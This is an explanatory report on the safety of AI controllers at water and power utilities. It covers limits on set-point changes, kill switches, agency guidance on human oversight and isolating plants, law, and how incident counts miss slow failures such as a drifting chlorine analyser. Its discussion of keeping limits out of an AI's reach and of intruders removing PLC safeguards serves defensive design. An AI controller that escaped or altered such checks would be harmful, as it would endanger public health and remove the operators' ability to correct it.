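| Error | No limits | Hourly limit only | Hourly limit and total limit |
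|---|---|---|---|
| AI suddenly asks for 0.2 mg/L | 0.2 at once | 1.0 after 4 hours, 0.2 after 20 hours | Stops at 1.0 after 4 hours |
| AI lowers the set-point by 0.01 mg/L a day | 0.2 after 100 days | 0.2 after 100 days | Stops at 1.0 after 20 days |

A fixed range, such as 0.8 to 1.5 mg/L, also limits the total change, but engineers have to make it wide enough for every season. A limit measured from an approved value can be tighter.

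The approved value has to stay fixed until a person resets it. If the PLC instead compared each set-point with the one 30 days earlier, a fall of 0.005 mg/L a day would amount to only 0.15 mg/L in any 30 days and could continue indefinitely. The same decline could continue if a person reset the value each month without testing the water.

Limits can also delay a correct response. If contaminated water suddenly needs an extra 0.4 mg/L of chlorine, a limit of 0.05 mg/L per hour delays the full correction by eight hours. Engineers could let the set-point rise faster than it falls, with a separate ceiling to prevent an overdose.

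Neither limit would have helped with the ageing analyser, because the set-point stayed at 1.0 mg/L throughout. A limit on the actual dose would have helped. A PLC programmed to alert an operator when the dose had fallen by 20% would have done so in week 16. All these limits have to be kept where the AI can't change them. An intruder who can rewrite the PLC's program can still remove them, as happened in the Iranian campaign of 2026.

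### Why a kill switch is not enough

A kill switch lets staff disconnect an AI controller immediately. This helps when a pump is plainly doing something wrong, but staff have to know there is a reason to use the switch. The ageing analyser's error lasts for 25 weeks, or 4,200 hours, so replacing a shutdown that takes an hour with an instant one would shorten it by about 0.02%.

Switching from the AI to a conventional controller may not fix the fault. An ordinary PLC that relies on the same faulty analyser will keep adding too little chlorine. On a grid, switching off a program that has run down the reserves doesn't restore them.

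A switch is more useful if an independent measurement can trigger it. A second analyser could switch the plant to a fixed dose whenever the real chlorine level fell below 0.7 mg/L, which would happen just after week 15. But a fault in the second analyser, or an attacker who falsified its readings, could also trigger the switch.

### What nine agencies advise about AI

The fullest official advice on AI in operational technology (OT) is the guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025. Its four principles are to understand AI's risks, consider whether the plant needs AI, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

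The agencies advise utilities to check whether an established tool would do the job before buying AI. Contracts should require suppliers to disclose the AI in their products, report any sign that it can give improper advice, and let the operator switch it off. Utilities should test the AI on separate equipment before trying it on the live plant. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

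They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI but the AI has no lasting connection back in. This works for forecasting and advice, but not for a closed-loop controller like K-water's, which has to send its chosen doses to the pump. A utility that wants such a controller must give the model some route to the equipment and guard that route.

The agencies want utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. A person can't realistically approve every dose at a plant that makes thousands of decisions a day. The agencies' more workable suggestion is to bring in a person when the AI crosses a safety threshold, another sensor gives a conflicting reading, or the state of the plant changes. Utilities should also decide in advance when control returns to a system without AI. Logs should record the AI under its own identity so that investigators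 can distinguish its commands from an operator's.

Any such threshold will produce false alarms, and the agencies tell utilities to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. A daily drift test with a 1% false alarm rate gives three or four false alarms a year. If real drift occurs once in five years, about 18 alarms in 19 are false, even if the test catches every real case. Staff may soon ignore the alarms unless they have a quick way to check each one, such as a hand test of the water.

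The guidance is voluntary and leaves the hardest choices to the utility. It gives no figures for how far a dose may change or how much accuracy a model may lose before staff switch it off. This is partly unavoidable because plants differ, but telling a small utility to set a threshold gives it little help. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT.

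### CI Fortify: running a plant cut off from other networks

On 28 July 2026, two days after the attacks in Minnesota began, CISA and its partners published advice on isolating vital systems. The advice is part of CI Fortify, an initiative that Australia started in 2025. CISA launched its own version in May 2026 (American Hospital Association, 2026), before the attacks, so the advice was probably not a response to them.

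The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) distinguishes separation from isolation. Separate networks share no active equipment, such as switches or routers. Isolation is the ability to disconnect vital systems and keep them running without the others. A utility has to separate its networks before it can physically isolate any systems.

Preparing to isolate a utility's vital systems takes six steps. The utility identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver its service, then finds out which customers, such as military bases, depend on that service and how much they need. It groups its systems by importance and exposure and maps every connection to the vital ones. It then builds points where staff can cut those connections and tests a plan for doing so.

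The plan can proceed in stages. In the guide's example, a fictional electricity transmission company first blocks remote access from employees' homes, then from its own premises. Next it cuts all links between OT and other networks, then the less important links to other companies' OT, and finally everything else. The company decides beforehand what will trigger each stage. The agencies recommend testing all vital systems together, because testing one alone may not reveal something it shares with another, such as a clock signal from the office network. They also recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan.

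The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encouraged operators to be able to run in isolation for three months. This would be hard for a plant that uses AI, because it would immediately lose access to any model in a supplier's cloud, and its demand forecasts would lose their weather data. The plant would need a local controller and staff who could run it for the full three months.

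Isolation has drawbacks even for systems without AI. The agencies warn that isolated systems miss software updates, that outsiders can see less of what is happening inside them, and that staff may bring in malware on memory sticks. Drift could also last longer, since a supplier could no longer spot a model whose accuracy was slipping. A utility could compensate by testing the water by hand more often while its systems are isolated.

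Complete isolation isn't always possible. A utility with scattered pumping stations may depend on a telephone company's lines, in which case the agencies recommend strong encryption from a dedicated device. They accept virtual networks, which use software settings to divide one set of equipment, only as a temporary measure. Isolation is also difficult for grid operators because they exchange schedules and measurements with their neighbours. The guide often uses "must" to describe best practice, not a legal duty.

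### What the law requires

#### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components in water and electricity supply. These duties include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports.

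Draft guidelines from May 2026 interpret the class narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, the AI must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and its user must be an organisation that the government has designated a "critical entity". AI that only improves efficiency or cuts costs is excluded. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

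In the examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, AI that serves as a pressure sensor in a water network is high-risk, but AI that forecasts grid imbalances is not. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but it excludes forecasting because the link to the harm is indirect. Gradual failure usually has an indirect link of this kind, so the draft's high-risk category leaves out much of the AI that could cause it.

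None of the examples covers an AI that sets a chlorine dose. A utility could describe such a system as a way to save chemicals, which suggests it is outside the class, or as protection against disease, which suggests it is inside. The final guidelines would be more useful to water utilities if they settled this.

The Act's dates leave another gap because high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt from its requirements unless their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. But a private water company that installs a controller in November 2027 might run it for years without meeting the requirements.

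#### North American grid rules

North America's reliability standards for the grid are binding, and regulators can fine companies that break them. One group, Critical Infrastructure Protection, includes rules on access to control systems, network boundaries and recovery plans. In March 2026, US federal regulators approved 11 revised standards in this group, mainly so that companies can run several virtual computers on one machine, according to the Federal Register (2026).

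Other standards cover how operators run the grid. They apply whether a person, conventional software or a learned model makes a decision, so an operator can't excuse an insecure grid by blaming its AI. That gives grid companies a strong reason to check whether the grid has lost safety margin. But the standards apply to large power stations and high-voltage lines, and leave out most of the local networks that deliver power to homes.

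#### American water rules

Water utilities face much weaker security rules. A 2018 federal law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their systems, including automated systems, every five years. It doesn't require them to fix particular weaknesses. In 2023, the EPA tried to add cybersecurity to the states' regular inspections of water systems but withdrew the plan after states challenged the agency's authority.

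The Water Cyber Shield Act, proposed in August 2026, would let the EPA assess water utilities and order repairs (MeriTalk, *Senate Bill Would Expand EPA’s Cyber Authority Over Water Systems*). Its prospects are uncertain. *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) reports that similar efforts have failed for most of two decades, largely because lawmakers didn't want to burden the smallest utilities. The American Water Works Association, the industry's main association, has asked Congress to consider another model, in which an independent body would write minimum rules under EPA oversight (*AWWA urges expanded U.S. cybersecurity support, measures*, 2026). This resembles NERC's role on the grid.

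Some states have set their own rules. New York now requires drinking water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to report cyber incidents within 24 hours, and those that serve more than 50,000 to monitor their networks. Sewage works must separate their OT from their office systems or secure the links between them, according to Mondaq's *New York’s New Water Systems And Public Utilities Cybersecurity Regulations*. Braham, with about 1,700 people, would be too small to fall under New York's drinking water rules or the 2018 federal law.

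A federal rule requiring many companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The rule applies to unauthorised actions, so a utility would not have to report that its own model had drifted for six months.

Federal drinking water rules are the closest thing the United States has to a binding safeguard against gradual failure. They require utilities to test for bacteria and disinfectant whether a person or a model sets the dose. The rules were not designed to check learned models, but the tests can reveal that a model is adding too little chlorine.

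### What small utilities can manage

Most of America's roughly 150,000 drinking water and wastewater providers are small. They typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several jobs and rely heavily on contractors, according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). Few can spare someone to monitor a network or check an AI model.

The Water Cyber Shield Act would authorise $300 million a year for security improvements. Split equally, that would be about $2,000 per provider, far less than a technician's salary. Existing grants can miss the smallest systems. For example, an $11.75 million EPA programme supports ten projects, all at midsize or large systems.

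Safeguards against gradual failure need little equipment but a lot of time. If a town has five sites and a daily check of each takes 20 minutes, including the drive, the checks take about 600 hours a year, or a third of one full-time job. A utility with two technicians might well buy AI to avoid that work, and would then lose the measurements it needs to tell whether the AI is right.

Small utilities can get outside help with some of this work. A Texas programme that began in August 2026 offers free assessments, repairs and defensive tools. Experts quoted by MeriTalk suggest pooling staff or asking data centre companies that depend on local water to help pay. Outside specialists can find an exposed controller remotely, but someone local still has to read the gauge and test the water. A town that can't staff those checks would be safer keeping AI in advisory mode or using an ordinary controller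 that its staff understand.

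## What the incident record can show about likelihood

Public records contain many sudden intrusions but only a handful of cases of slow sabotage, such as Stuxnet and Maroochy. Slow failures may be rare, but they may also be underrecorded, because most people who compile these records count only attacks and usually learn of an attack when something visibly stops.

### Counts of attacks with physical effects

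*2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) provides the most useful annual count because it lists every case, so readers can check them. It counts 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. The count includes deliberate attacks that became public and had a physical effect, such as stopping production or damaging equipment, even if they reached only office computers. Ginter works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells the kind of hardware barriers the report recommends.

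Most of the 57 victims were manufacturers, food companies or transport businesses. Only three cases are classed as electric power or water, and hacktivists, who attack for political reasons, carried out all three. They opened a valve at a Norwegian dam, stopped a small hydroelectric plant in Poland and tampered with the pressure at a Canadian water utility. The dam released an extra 497 litres a second for four hours into a river that can carry 20,000 litres a second. The count excludes the December 2025 attack on Polish wind and solar farms because the power stayed on.

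Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, praises the report but warns that its numbers are too small for percentages to mean much. Ginter and his co-authors say that combined attacks by states and hacktivists doubled from 7 to 14, but Peterson points out that attacks by states fell from 6 to 3 while those by hacktivists rose from 1 to 11. Even the fall in the total may be due to chance. If attacks happened independently and at a constant rate, the totals for two such years would differ by 19 or more about one time in ten.

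The total also depends on what counts as one attack. The report counts a Ukrainian operation that affected about 400 Russian military sites as one case. By that method, the July 2026 attacks on American water systems, which reached utilities in at least 12 states, might add only one case to the next count.

Companies that run the North American high-voltage grid must report compromises of their control systems, and attempts at them, under a NERC standard. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) counts 16 reports in four years. None was a "reportable" incident, the category for attacks that compromise or disrupt a covered system. The three reports from 2024 involved failed logins and a network scan that a firewall blocked. RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026) puts the 2025 total at one, the lowest on record.

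These filings are good evidence that hackers rarely, if ever, disrupt the North American high-voltage grid. They are weaker evidence about hidden access, because a company can report only what it has detected, and intruders such as Volt Typhoon can go unnoticed for years. They are also a poor measure of attempts, since NERC is still drafting a minimum standard for which attempts companies must report.

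Counts for the same region and year can differ. Only one of NERC's three reports for 2024 came from the western grid, but WECC, which oversees reliability there, lists four cyber incidents in its *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025). WECC also counted 220 physical security incidents, up from 107 the year before. It attributes the increase largely to one company that reported many more minor incidents.

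Surveys produce much higher figures. For *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, Christopher (2025) surveyed 330 industrial security professionals on behalf of the SANS Institute, a training company. In the previous 12 months, 22% had a security incident in their control systems, and 40% of those incidents disrupted operations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over Half of Organizations Report Serious OT Security Incidents* describes another SANS survey, in which over half of more than 180 professionals reported an operational technology (OT) incident. The results differ too much for both surveys to have covered the same population and used the same definition of an incident. OPSWAT, which sells security products for infrastructure, sponsored the first survey and worked with SANS on the second (OPSWAT, 2025).

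Dragos' *Launched* (2026), which summarises its annual review, gives the largest number. It reports that ransomware groups affected 3,300 industrial organisations in 2025, more than two-thirds of them manufacturers.

| Source | What it counts | Result | Commercial or official interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginter and colleagues | Deliberate, public attacks with physical effects, all industry | 57 in 2025, 3 in power or water | Waterfall sells security hardware |
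| NERC | Compromises and attempts on the high-voltage grid | 16 reports in 2021–2024, none a compromise | Sets the standards that reporting companies must meet |
| Christopher | Incidents that 330 respondents recalled | 22% had one, 40% of them disruptive | SANS sells training; OPSWAT sponsored the survey |
| Dragos | Industrial organisations that ransomware affected | 3,300 in 2025 | Sells OT monitoring |

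The first two rows are the most relevant to sudden physical harm at power and water utilities. Before the wave of July 2026, they indicate a few publicly known cases a year, most of them minor.

### How many attacks stay secret

Ginter and colleagues accept that their count is too low, but argue that it isn't missing many serious attacks. Outages are hard to hide, and the specialists who respond to attacks have given them no hint of a cover-up. They also cite Christopher's survey, in which 15% of the incidents involved a degraded or failed engineering system. That comes to about ten respondents, which they call a small number.

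Ten is a small number only because the sample is small; it is 3% of the respondents. If 3% of 10,000 similar organisations had such an incident each year, there would be 300, more than five times the published count. The survey can't establish that figure either. SANS did not draw a random sample, and its incidents include employees' mistakes and minor faults that Ginter and his co-authors would exclude, so the survey is the wrong evidence for their conclusion.

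Secrecy probably hides few large sudden failures, because a blackout or water outage is hard to keep out of the news. This reasoning doesn't apply to slow failures, which may do a great deal of harm before anyone loses service.

### No confirmed failure of an AI controller

No AI controller has been publicly confirmed to have caused a loss of service or physical harm at a power or water utility. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because none of the main records was designed to find them.

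Ginter's count excludes errors, equipment failures and software failures, so it would omit an incident in which a model mistakenly added too little treatment chemical to a town's water. NERC's filings cover only cyber incidents. Power Magazine sorted 15 major blackouts of 2025 by cause, but its category "protection or control system malfunction" could include faults in a learned model, faults in conventional software or a badly set relay.

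The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies AI incidents from news articles. Its entry on the Monterrey intrusion, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility*, labels the case an AI incident because the attackers used AI, although no AI was running the water system. AI also generated the entry's summary and the reasoning behind its label. A count of the monitor's entries about AI and water would include this attack even though the utility was not AI-controlled, and would miss any failure that no journalist had covered.

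Public accounts may also be too vague to show whether AI was involved. Ginter and his co-authors found that 65% of the incident reports from 2025 did not explain how the attack had impaired operations. Reports that omit this are unlikely to identify the kind of software that controlled the equipment.

### Why slow failures go uncounted

Slow failures are hard to count because they may not have a clear start. The ageing chlorine analyser described earlier does not fail in any particular week. If a technician finds the error in week ten and recalibrates the instrument, the maintenance log records a routine calibration. Utilities correct small errors like this all the time, and nobody counts them.

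Visible harm usually has a plausible ordinary explanation, as it did at Maroochy and Natanz. Dragos says 30% of its incident response cases began with operational problems the owners could not explain, and 82% of organisations lack clear criteria for when an anomaly should lead to a cyber investigation. These figures come from Dragos's own customers and assessments.

The 30% figure is the share of Dragos' cases that began as unexplained faults. It doesn't measure how often an unexplained fault turns out to be a cyberattack. Suppose utilities have 10,000 unexplained faults in a year, and Dragos investigates 100 cyber incidents, 30 of which began as such faults. Then 0.3% of the faults led to a Dragos case. The other faults might have come from worn parts or from sabotage that nobody recognised, and the 30% figure doesn't show how many came from each.

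SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap Between Fast Detection and Slow* (2025) reports that security teams have the least visibility near the controllers and the physical process, where slow sabotage would take place. Survey respondents detected nearly half of their known incidents within 24 hours, but that figure excludes any sabotage that is still unnoticed. Fifteen percent of respondents did not know whether they had had an incident.

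Utilities often don't have to report a slow failure. American electricity companies must tell the Department of Energy about an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 MW of customer demand for 15 minutes, or about deliberately cutting off 100 MW in an emergency. A company that gradually lost 400 MW of safety margin while serving every customer would meet neither condition. Water utilities do have to report water with too little disinfectant, but they may not notice the shortage if the analyser that measures it has drifted and shows the right amount.

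Late discovery lowers recent totals further. Stuxnet went undiscovered for about three years, and fast16 for more than 20. A count of 2025 attacks, published in early 2026, is likely to miss any that are similarly well hidden.

### What zero known cases can rule out

Suppose 10,000 utilities have run for one year, or 1,000 utilities for ten years. Either way, the record covers 10,000 utility-years. If failures happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance that nobody detects any is:

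P(no known cases) = e^(−rate × utility-years × chance of detection)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with no known cases, statisticians often set this chance at 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the 95% upper bound is:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ (utility-years × chance of detection)

If no failures are recorded in 10,000 utility-years and people would detect 90% of them, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 9,000, or one per 3,000 utility-years. With only 5% detection, the bound rises to 3 ÷ 500, or about one per 167 utility-years, which is 18 times as high. These detection rates are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

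Experience with AI control is also far shorter than 10,000 years. K-water began with one plant in 2020 and had converted 43 by 2025. If it converted them at a steady pace, they would have run for a combined total of very roughly 150 plant-years by late 2026. The table applies the formula to both totals.

| Chance of detecting a failure | Upper bound after 10,000 utility-years | Upper bound after 150 plant-years |
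|---|---|---|
| 90% | One per 3,000 years | One per 45 years |
| 50% | One per 1,700 years | One per 25 years |
| 5% | One per 167 years | One per 2.5 years |

The bottom right figure, a failure at a Korean plant every two and a half years, is an upper limit, and the true rate could be close to zero. But a clean record of this length can rule out frequent slow failures only if someone would have noticed them. The 150 plant-years may also overstate the experience, because the plants may not be under AI control all the time, and their failures may not be independent since they share a design.

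Better detection could tighten the bound much faster than more years of operation would. If independent water tests raised the chance of detection from 5% to 90%, one year of clean results would tighten the bound as much as 18 years of clean results without them.

### False alarms in Illinois and Florida

The record can also include reports of attacks that never happened. In November 2011, a pump burnt out at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. Staff found that someone had logged in to the control system from a Russian internet address several months earlier. A state intelligence centre reported a cyber intrusion, and the press described it as possibly the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility.

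The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He had used his own account while on holiday in Russia in June, after the district asked him to look at some data. His name was beside the login, so the investigators could have settled the matter with one phone call to him. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security found no evidence of an intrusion.

It is harder to determine what happened in Oldsmar, Florida. On 5 February 2021, an operator at the city's water plant reported seeing the cursor move by itself and raise the set-point for sodium hydroxide from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Sodium hydroxide reduces the water's acidity but is dangerous at high doses. The operator changed the setting back at once, and the water stayed safe. The county sheriff announced an intrusion, and federal agencies issued a warning to other utilities within a week.

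In 2023, Al Braithwaite, who had been Oldsmar's city manager at the time, called the episode a "non-event" and said the employee had probably caused it by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion was responsible. A break-in is still possible because the plant's remote access was poorly protected, so a careful database would list Oldsmar as unconfirmed.

False alarms matter more when the counts are small. Ginter's list for 2025 has three power and water cases, so if one were a mistake, the list would overstate the true count by half. False alarms are also a reason to limit any correction for hidden sabotage. Investigators who treated every worn pump with an odd login in its history as a possible attack would find more real cases, but also many more false alarms like the one in Illinois.

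### Gartner's forecast for 2028

With so little data on AI failures, some of the most quoted claims about their likelihood are forecasts. Gartner (2026), which sells business and technology research, predicted in February that "misconfigured AI" would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The mistake might be a faulty update or a misplaced decimal point. In Gartner's example, a model misreads demand as a sign of instability and cuts off power to whole regions.

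Gartner's announcement gives no probability, so readers can't tell whether Gartner thinks the event is nearly certain or only likely enough to plan for. It also gives no method or past failure rate, but it refers clients to a longer report, which may explain more.

Public evidence does not support the announcement's further claim that modern power networks rely on AI to balance generation and consumption in real time, if "AI" means learned models. If Gartner assumed in its forecast that learned models already balance national grids, the forecast probably overstates the risk for the next two years.

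It would be hard to tell whether the prediction had come true, because its terms are vague. "By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. A shutdown might be a national blackout or an hour without water in one city. Under CISA's broad definition of AI, even a wrongly set PLC could count as misconfigured AI. It is unclear whether an event like Spain's 2025 blackout would qualify. Badly chosen settings on automatic equipment contributed to it, but Spain belongs to the G20 only through the European Union.

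Gartner's prediction would need fixed terms to be usable. For example, it could count only an outage in which at least 100,000 customers in a G20 member country lose service for an hour or more before the end of 2028, and an official investigation names the configuration of a learned model as a main cause. Such an outage seems possible but unlikely, since few learned models have enough authority over a large system to cause one. A small local outage that someone blames on AI is much more likely, and Gartner's wording might allow that to count.

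Both versions of Gartner's forecast cover only sudden failures. An AI controller could underdose a city's water throughout 2027 without shutting anything down, and this would not fulfill the forecast.
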